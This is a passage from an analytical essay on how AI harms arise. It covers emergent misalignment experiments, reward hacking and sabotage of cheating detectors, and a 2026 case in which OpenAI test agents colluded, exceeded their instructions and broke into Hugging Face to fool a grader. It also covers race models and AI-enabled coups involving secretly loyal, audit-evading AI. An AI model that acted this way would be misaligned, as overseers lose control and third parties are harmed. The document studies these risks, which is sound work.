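In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned, or further trained, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another AI model graded about 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions as misaligned. In some, the model recommended that AI enslave humanity, and in others it gave users dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no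 such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time. Several open models showed the effect too, though mostly more weakly.

Two control models gave no misaligned answers. The researchers fine-tuned one on secure code and the other on the same insecure code, but changed the users' requests in the second case so that they asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and it seems to matter that the assistant was harming someone who trusted it. A third model, "jailbroken" by training it to comply with harmful requests, complied with them much more often than the insecure-code model but gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The effect is therefore different from a model simply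 becoming less likely to refuse.

They could also hide the misalignment by training a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. The model's other answers were then misaligned only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model.

Later experiments made the effect stronger. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports instead of code, and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. They found the effect even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Betley and colleagues reported rates as high as 50 per cent in an extended version of their work, published in *Nature* in January 2026.

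The leading explanation is that the model learns a character instead of a skill. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of internal activity in OpenAI models that was strongest on text by or about morally dubious characters, and that grew stronger after harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening the pattern produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it reduced them. In the post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported that they could make a model give bad advice about medicine alone, but only by penalising it for changing its behaviour elsewhere. Becoming misaligned in general fitted the training examples with a smaller change to the model.

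A gang that fine-tunes an open model to cheat pensioners may therefore end up with an AI that is also inclined to cheat the gang. Honest people in the gang's place would not have trained the model that way, so replacing the gang removes the misalignment as well as the misuse. A mixed case could plausibly begin this way, but the experiments are far from showing a catastrophe. They mostly measured short answers to questions. The models usually still gave acceptable answers, and they showed little sign of a stable goal that they would pursue over weeks or conceal from their owners. A model whose answers express a wish to enslave humanity is easy to catch, unless somebody has trained it to give such answers only when a trigger is present. Wang and colleagues also found that training on a few hundred good examples restored an affected model's alignment, although a gang might not bother to do that.

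*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that came closer to the careless deployer's mistake. The researchers trained a model on real programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and rewarded it only for results, not for malice. Once the model had learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways. For example, in 12 per cent of runs it tried to sabotage code meant to help researchers detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it went on cheating but the other misbehaviour mostly disappeared. However, the researchers had told the model about the cheats beforehand and had chosen tasks where the cheats worked, so the 12 per cent is not an estimate of how often ordinary training goes wrong.

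### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research carried out a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour.

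OpenAI had asked for offensive cyber work, but only against practice targets. Its test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a program to break into and a particular flaw to use. The agent had to retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that the agent could use only the specified flaw and would fail if it did anything else. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

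The agents were meant to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, running code on 41 of its production servers and copying four private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Their main motive was to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool the program. OpenAI's program made no such check, so they could have submitted the flags days earlier and passed.

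The agents knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One of them reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some declined to take part. When one agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as social engineering, even though it was apparently the same agent that had found the leaked Hugging Face credentials. METR concluded that ethical doubts only rarely limited what the agents did. A few considered telling a human about the hacking, but none tried to.

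One agent stopped because it recognised that Hugging Face was not its target. Another agent, which had no authority to give orders, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and obeyed. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and had unintentionally rewarded some cheating during training. The breach therefore had causes within the system and its training, which meets the definition of misalignment. It also fits Shah and colleagues' definition, because the agents acted knowingly. There was no misuse, because nobody at OpenAI wanted to hack Hugging Face.

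### How much OpenAI had left open

OpenAI deliberately switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, for the sensible purpose of measuring what the models could do. The lack of monitoring is harder to defend, because OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though this estimate has the benefit of hindsight because it refers to the monitors in use after the incident.

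OpenAI had also had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using such a board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They removed the access they had found and restarted cyber tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response had not yet understood how important the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

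On the published account, this looks more like negligence than recklessness, because there is no evidence that anyone saw that the agents might attack outsiders and ran the tests anyway. That could change if one combines what different employees knew. A US appeals court allowed this in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), treating a bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge. There is a good argument for doing the same with AI developers, since otherwise a large company could avoid ever counting as reckless by making sure that nobody received all of the warnings. It is also hard to say whether any of OpenAI's lapses was a gross departure from reasonable care, because hardly anyone had run tests like these before.

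The but-for test gives the same result as for the careless deployer. Aligned agents would have stayed within the test, and more careful staff might well have prevented the breach by running the monitors or stopping the tests in June. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure also depended on the setting, and could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI repeated the tests with the instructions and software its customers get.

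Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which had obvious reasons to want the incident to look like an unlucky combination of circumstances. METR took no payment for its investigation and had access to about 1,300 full transcripts. But OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine, and the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies but said they could not rule them out.

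### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Each time, the models were doing a "capture the flag" exercise with a fictional scenario. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reported that a "configuration error" had left the models with internet access, which let them reach real organisations. They used simple methods such as exploiting weak passwords, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The earliest incident was in April and went unnoticed for about three months.

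This resembles the Hugging Face breach but may belong in another category. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, all three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. If so, they did not know they were harming anyone, and Shah and colleagues would class the harm as a mistake. Even a perfectly aligned AI would have attacked the same systems if it had been just as certain they were fake. The law similarly excuses someone who takes another person's umbrella, thinking it is his own. The fault then lies with the people who set up or supervised the test. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although an outside partner was involved.

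How far this excuses the models depends on what evidence they had encountered. Real computer systems usually contain some evidence that they are real, and an AI that keeps ignoring it in order to finish its task is no longer simply mistaken, but more like a person who buys a suspiciously cheap bicycle and avoids asking where it came from. Classifying the incidents confidently would require knowing when a careful reader of the same evidence would have stopped.

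Agents from other developers have also exceeded their instructions. METR refers to reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards, and cites an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, about unsanctioned behaviour during its cyber testing. A developer who finds such a board has good reason to stop the test, even though leaving a note for another agent may do no harm. OpenAI's agents left their first note on 12 May, and two months later they were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

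### An attack that people directed

Comparing the incidents of 2026 with an ordinary case of misuse makes them easier to classify. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from exploring a system to breaking into it.

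AI did most of the work in the GTG-1002 break-ins, as it did in the Hugging Face breach, so the amount of work a machine does is a poor guide to whether a case is misuse. The deciding fact is that the people in charge of GTG-1002 wanted the break-ins, which would count as purpose under the Code.

Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. These errors are better classed as mistakes than as misalignment, so they do not make the campaign a mixed case. Anthropic described them as hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model produces as if they were true, and gave no evidence that Claude knew it was wrong or was trying to hinder the spies. The errors also did not contribute to the harm, because they forced the operators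 to check Claude's results and made full automation harder.

The operators got Claude's help partly by telling it that it was doing a defensive test for a legitimate security company. In Anthropic's tests the following year, the models attacked real organisations because they thought they were in an exercise. The same tendency to attack when a task looks like a test can serve a spy who lies about his purpose or cause harm when an honest tester misconfigures the test. Training a model to check whether a target is real before attacking it would help in both cases.

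### From breaches to catastrophes

None of these incidents was a catastrophe or close to one, but the Hugging Face breach is useful evidence about some of the steps that could lead to one. It shows that agents will sometimes knowingly exceed their instructions to complete a task, even a trivial one. It also shows that copies of a model can cooperate on a large scale without anyone asking them to. Many agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. People who worry about AI takeover often assume that many copies of an AI would work together, and the breach is a real example of that.

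The evidence about motives is more reassuring. The agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of seeking lasting power. METR found that they frequently tried to deceive automated checks but only rarely, and weakly, reasoned about hiding from people. They also seem rather unlike the cartoonishly evil models in the emergent misalignment experiments. The breach more closely resembles the Anthropic experiment because it too followed training that rewarded cheating. However, METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose or, more importantly, whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

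It isn't possible to calculate a probability of catastrophe from such incidents. METR has documented 44 cases of agents that acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is too many to dismiss the Hugging Face breach as a freak event. But nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed or unpublished, or how many runs produced the 44. The sample is also biased, because an AI that was good at hiding its intentions would be more dangerous than any of these and less likely to appear in the list.

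One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also calls it a warning shot, and expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon be able to do the same. If that is right, the next careless deployer could be a much smaller company with no security team, though it will have less of an excuse. In July 2026 a developer could still claim not to have realised that agents in a sealed test might organise themselves and attack a third party. Anyone who has read the August reports and runs such a test without monitoring is aware of the risk, and will be accused of recklessness if something goes wrong.

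## Races driven by fear of what a rival would do with AI

A developer who knowingly takes a risk with AI may excuse it by saying that someone worse would otherwise have built the AI first. The fearful racer cut her safety work for this reason. Finding and correcting an AI's faults takes time, and each month she spent on it would have improved her rival's chances of finishing first. Her fear can therefore lead to a misaligned AI even if the rival never misuses AI.

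The United States built the first atomic bomb largely for fear that Nazi Germany would build one, but by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that German scientists were nowhere near succeeding. The American physicists had also considered whether a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes one of them, Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. An early mathematical model of AI races depends on the same comparison between a rival's victory and a disaster for everyone.

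### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first true AI, on the assumption that it will be extremely powerful. There are n teams, and three quantities describe each of them:

- **Capability (c)** is how good the team is at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and µ.
- **Safety (s)** is the level of precaution the team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (total).
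- **Enmity (e)** is how bad a rival's success looks to the team. At 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team has a skill level c and a level of precaution s. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. µ measures how much skill matters. If µ is large, a team gains very little by skipping precautions, but if µ is close to 0, the most reckless team wins.

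Armstrong and colleagues do not mention misuse, and enmity in their model could come from wounded pride. But expecting a rival to do something terrible with AI is also a good reason for enmity, and the disaster they have in mind is a powerful AI that its makers failed to control. Read this way, the model shows how fear of misuse can produce misalignment. Compton's e was below 1, but someone who thinks rule by a dictator with an obedient AI would be as bad as rule by the AI itself has an e of 1.

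The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. Where that is depends on what they know:

- **No team knows anyone's capability, even its own.** Every team chooses s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is less than en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.
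- **Every team knows everyone's capability.** The most capable team wins with s = ∆/e, up to a maximum of 1, where ∆ is its lead over the second team. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is less than e. For larger µ, one adds (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

The first result comes from comparing what a team gains and loses by cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Its own win is worth s to it on average and a rival's is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and the cut makes those wins riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

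Setting µ at 1 gives these chances of disaster:

| | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, lower enmity always makes the race safer. Adding teams makes it more dangerous if teams know every team's capability, or if they know none, including their own. Adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. When e is 0.5 and µ is 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

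Armstrong and colleagues find, surprisingly, that the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. They suggest that teams could sometimes keep what they know secret, but admit that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other.

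The percentages mean little on their own because nobody knows the value of µ for AI. The model also assumes that every team has the same enmity and chooses its safety level only once. It is mainly useful for showing that fear alone can lead competent teams to accept a large chance of a disaster that none of them wants.

### An invented example

A simpler example with invented numbers shows how much fear it takes. One actor chooses between careful and hasty work, while its rival's safety, r, stays at 0.7. The actor values the outcomes as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so its expected value is

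p × s + (1 − p) × r × (1 − e),

where p is its chance of winning and s its own safety. Careful work gives p = 0.4 and s = 0.9, and haste gives p = 0.6 and s = 0.7.

| | Actor wins safely | Rival wins safely | Disaster | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 36% | 42% | 22% | 0.78 − 0.42e |
| Hasty | 42% | 28% | 30% | 0.70 − 0.28e |

Haste lowers the rival's chance of a safe win by 14 percentage points, raises the actor's own chance of one by six points, and raises the chance of disaster by eight. An actor who doesn't mind the rival winning would never accept that trade, but haste is worthwhile once e is above 8/14, or about 0.57.

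One can also read e as the probability the actor assigns to the rival doing something as bad as a disaster if it wins, assuming that the rival's win would otherwise be as good as the actor's own. If the rival would in fact do something that bad, haste lowers the total chance of catastrophe, counting both disasters and the rival's misuse, from 64 to 58 per cent. If the rival is harmless, haste raises it from 22 to 30 per cent. So haste can be the right choice, but only for an actor with good grounds for believing that the rival would do something that bad.

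The example favours haste because the rival in it doesn't react. If the rival responds by cutting its own safety to 0.5, it regains its old chance of winning. The chance of disaster is then 42 per cent, and the actor is worse off than when both were more careful, however much it fears the rival.

The eight extra points in the original example count as misalignment under all five labelling rules tested earlier, because nobody wanted the disaster and an aligned AI would have prevented it. They are also mixed cases, because fear of misuse led developers to rush. Someone forecasting misuse would find none to count here, and someone forecasting misalignment might also miss these points by assuming that developers will be careful.

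The label also makes a simple remedy easy to miss. If the actor's e is 0.6, evidence about the rival that lowers it to 0.5 will remove all eight points without any change to either AI. Exaggerating the danger can add the same eight points just as easily.

### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman apply this kind of reasoning to states. They criticize the proposal that the United States should launch a modern Manhattan Project to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before China does. They grant two assumptions behind the proposal. The first is that ASI would give its builder a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The second is that states are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what ASI could do. They argue that anyone who accepts both should expect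 a race to be extremely dangerous.

If ASI would let America disarm China, then China has a strong reason to attack American data centres before ASI is built. America could avoid an attack if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. Secrecy would also help, though such a large project would be hard to hide. Otherwise China would have to believe that it could win, and then the race would be too close for America to spend time on safety. If China could steal the technology, it might not need to attack, but America would lose its lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites Katzke and Futerman, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

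If America avoids a war, it still has to control the ASI. Katzke and Futerman argue that the military assumption itself makes failure more likely, though they don't estimate how likely failure is. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability. Control methods that worked before the leap might then fail, and there would be little time to find new ones. The same assumption also makes failure worse, because the uncontrolled AI could defeat every army.

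Even an obedient ASI might not preserve American democracy. Whoever controlled it, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country as well as over China. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a successful coup far more likely. A race to stop one government from using AI to take over could therefore lead to a human takeover anyway, by a different group.

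They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. On these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is more than one in nine. Inspections could therefore miss a lot and still give each side enough confidence to hold back.

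But the conclusion depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If it were worth 12, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did. That is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with 1 instead of 10. A government that trusts itself with ASI and expects to be able to control it might well choose 12. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to choose a lower number, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is, so they cannot show that the number is below 10.

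Another of their examples shows how a rational state could still decide to race. In the example, America thinks that if it builds ASI, there is a 10 per cent chance of a loss of control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI, which it considers as bad as a loss of control. It therefore goes ahead. By the same reasoning, America would hold back if an agreement reduced the chance of China building ASI to below 10 per cent.

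Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to study when self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, apparently describing the same model, lists four possible outcomes: both countries pause, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. Trust alone would not prevent the last outcome. According to the newspaper, the laggard stops sprinting when it sees catastrophe as worse than it did before, and cutting off its chips doesn't change its view. Any agreement is rational in fewer situations when the winner stands to gain more.

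An agreement would also need verification. Katzke and Futerman think that an ASI project would need huge data centres, which other countries could see, though they accept that more efficient methods could change this. The New Indian Express objects that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Inspectors inside the building would learn more, but a state might not let them in for fear that they would also learn its military secrets. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives another reason to limit what inspectors report. They could reassure a state that its rival is keeping to the agreement, but if they also reported exactly how close behind the rival was, the race might start again.

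### The case for a cautious leader

People who want a careful developer to stay ahead can accept much of this. Their best argument is that a lead lets a developer be more cautious. In the invented example, the actor could improve its chance of winning only by cutting safety. If it could instead raise p to 0.6 with better chips and keep s at 0.9, the chance of disaster would fall to 18 per cent, lower than under either of the original choices.

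Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds a version of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that refusing to build AI would either deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, but that rushing would be reckless. He proposes outside evaluators inside each company and coordination among democracies and, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he denies that he wants to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says he wants Anthropic to set an example that other companies feel pressure to copy. He admits that this works better when Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

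The argument requires a lead large enough that the leader can slow down without falling behind. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks America has one, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore slow down, devote more resources to safety and security, and still match China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and says the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not learn from American work. Part of China's speed therefore depends on America's, so an American slowdown would probably shrink the lead less than one might expect.

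The lead also has to be hard to steal. Parrack calls it "functionally illusory" if another state can copy the models or their secrets overnight, and he says American laboratories are not on track to prevent that. Slowing down would give them time to improve their security, but if they didn't improve it, they would lose part of the lead and the rest would still be easy to steal.

The leader also has to use its lead for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone's capability is known, the leader chooses a safety level of ∆/e, where ∆ is its lead in capability and e is the runner-up's enmity. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than ∆ below the leader's level, s. Winning that way would be worth at most s − ∆ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so it has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than ∆/e. How cautious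 the leader can be without being overtaken thus depends partly on how much the runner-up fears it. A policy that increased America's lead by a fifth but made China a third more fearful would leave America less room for caution. Katzke and Futerman note that in 2024 Amodei called for "robust military superiority" leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, which is unlikely to have reassured China's leaders.

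The fear of a rival also has to be justified. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the grave danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that America will still control it.

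Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism instead of arguing for it. The possibility of building AI safely is the most important condition for racing, because winning with an AI that nobody can control would not keep power out of authoritarian hands for long in any useful sense. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that a catastrophic failure of control would not spare the coalition's members.

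### Which rivals people fear, and why

The rival that American companies and officials fear is usually China. In 2025 Anthropic wanted to keep authoritarian countries from using AI "to establish global military dominance". Later that year, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on the company's behalf that advanced chips and the tools for making them were the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. In 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI.

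The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* lists some of the things Amodei thinks powerful AI might make possible, including swarms of billions of armed drones and a global dictatorship that can see everything anyone does. He worries about China in particular because it already runs "a high-tech surveillance state". These forms of misuse could justify a high e. He also fears bioterrorism, but a terrorist could use an American model as easily as a Chinese one, so beating China would do little to prevent it.

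Politicians have said less about what they fear. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express. Both remarks imply that the stakes are very high, but neither man explains in them what China would do with AI. Kumari also reports that the two main worries of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, were losing control of AI and too much power ending up with one person or company, which could be American.

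China's response suggests that the fear is mutual. Amodei's September essay asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported the commerce ministry's hostile reply. The state-run *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A plan meant to make the race safer may therefore have raised China's fear. Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026) reported that Amodei, in a television interview, called the possibility that China would not slow down the "hardest dilemma" because the military incentives are so strong. He has also welcomed a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

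Some people in the industry want a way to slow down before they need one. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (Fist and Khan) reports that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support international work on tools for slowing down. Anthropic went further in November 2026 and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also began to wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model help build later ones, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Six weeks is roughly a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of the lead over China.

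American companies have less room to wait for each other. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that they are rarely more than a few months apart, and notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Companies that close together would keep racing even without a fear of dictatorship, and Amodei himself blames commercial incentives for the race to the bottom. If a company would have hurried for the money anyway, fear of China was not a cause of any disaster that followed under the but-for test, and the company counts as a careless deployer, however often its executives mentioned that fear.

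## Power-seekers who lose control of the AI they rely on

Unlike a developer racing a rival, someone who plans to seize a country with AI may have plenty of time to check the system, but he can't let many people help him, because most of them would try to stop him. He therefore gives a great deal of power to a system that hardly anyone has examined for him. The failed ruler lost his country this way, and other plotters would have much the same problem.

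### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

*AI-enabled coups*, an April 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, describes how a small group could use AI to seize a state. It considers AI that is better than the top human experts at the skills a coup requires, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers.

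Coups are fairly common. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that more than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, though mostly outside mature democracies. What protects people everywhere, to some extent, is that a ruler needs soldiers, officials and workers, and they can refuse to help him. The report describes three ways in which AI could weaken this protection:

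- **Singular loyalty:** leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them alone. They can do this openly. Davidson thinks it might even be legal in the United States to program military robots to follow the president's instructions.
- **Secret loyalty:** the head of an AI project builds systems that seem to serve everyone but really serve him. Military robots might pass their security tests and carry out a coup after the army has deployed them.
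- **Exclusive access:** a few executives or officials keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to gain power until they can stage a coup. Davidson estimates that 1 per cent of a leading project's computing power could do the work of a million clever people plotting full time.

The three can reinforce each other. For example, a chief executive with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to plant loyalties that nobody else's AI could detect.

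Which of the three matters most depends on the plotter. In the AXRP podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says a president can act in plain sight and claim good reasons for each step. A company has to keep its AI's loyalty secret, which is technically harder, and somebody might expose it years later by running a new test on an old copy of the model. The company's general-purpose AI would probably not control the army's drones directly. It would have to help design hundreds of specialised military systems and ensure they all ultimately answered to the company.

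Neither the human plotter nor the AI needs to control the whole army. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds by convincing soldiers that it has already succeeded. That is why plotters like to capture radio stations. If 10 per cent of a robot army were secretly loyal to a human plotter, and the other 90 per cent were programmed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, he could win. An AI acting for itself could win in the same way.

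### The step where the two arguments differ

Davidson compares his argument with the usual one for AI takeover. Each has three steps:

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| 2 | **The AI is misaligned and seeks power** | **A small group controls the AI** |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

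The only independent difference is in step 2. Step 3 also differs in who benefits, but that follows from whether the AI pursues its own aims or the group's.

The two versions of step 2 conflict less than they seem to, because "controls" can mean two things. A group may control an AI in the sense that nobody else can use it, or in the sense that it does what the group wants, and the first kind of control doesn't guarantee the second. If a group has only the first kind over a misaligned AI, both versions of step 2 are true, or at least appear to be, and the coup may end as an AI takeover.

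The coup argument normally sets aside the possibility that power-seekers lose control of their AI. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, said they would imagine that the alignment problem had "largely been resolved", at least for practical purposes. This assumption is a sensible way to isolate the danger from ambitious people, and it shows that good alignment would not be enough to make AI safe. But it leaves out people who attempt a coup with AI they wrongly believe is aligned.

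### How a plotter helps a misaligned AI

In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, Finnveden gave two reasons why a coup attempt would make it easier for misaligned AI to take power. The first is that the plotter must trust the AI to seize power for him. An AI trying to take over a country normally has to get weapons, money and official passwords without anyone noticing, but the plotter would provide them and tell his staff not to ask questions.

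Finnveden's second reason is that the plotter can't easily use people to control the AI while it works, because most people oppose his plan. An honest developer can have thousands of employees read logs, test models and report anything odd. If the general did that, his employees would learn of the plot and report him. He could employ a few trusted friends instead, but they might not know much about AI, and they would have to watch a system that works much faster than they do. He could also use a second AI to watch the first, but he would then have to trust the second AI.

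A longer reply in the same discussion, apparently Davidson's, lists other things a plotter might do:

1. He might train an advanced AI to hide its secret loyalties from everyone else and to pass alignment audits dishonestly. If the AI also has aims of its own, it has now had expert lessons in hiding them.
2. He might deploy AI widely without proper safeguards. Monitoring meant to catch a disobedient AI could also catch a disloyal executive, so he has a reason to weaken it.
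3. He might get one company's AI into the military. A fault in that AI would then be present throughout the armed forces, with no other company's systems to oppose it.
4. He might carry out plans from his AI adviser that he doesn't fully understand and that nobody independent has checked. A misaligned adviser could add a step that serves only itself, and the plotter probably wouldn't recognise it.

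The reply adds that the possibility of a coup can raise the risk before anyone attempts one. If someone can use AI to take over the world, the winner of an AI race gets to personally dominate the losers, so everyone has more reason to hurry. Another participant suggested that leaders who fear a coup might put their own allies in charge of AI companies. In the race model, this is enmity between people in the same country, which can also lead them to cut their safety work.

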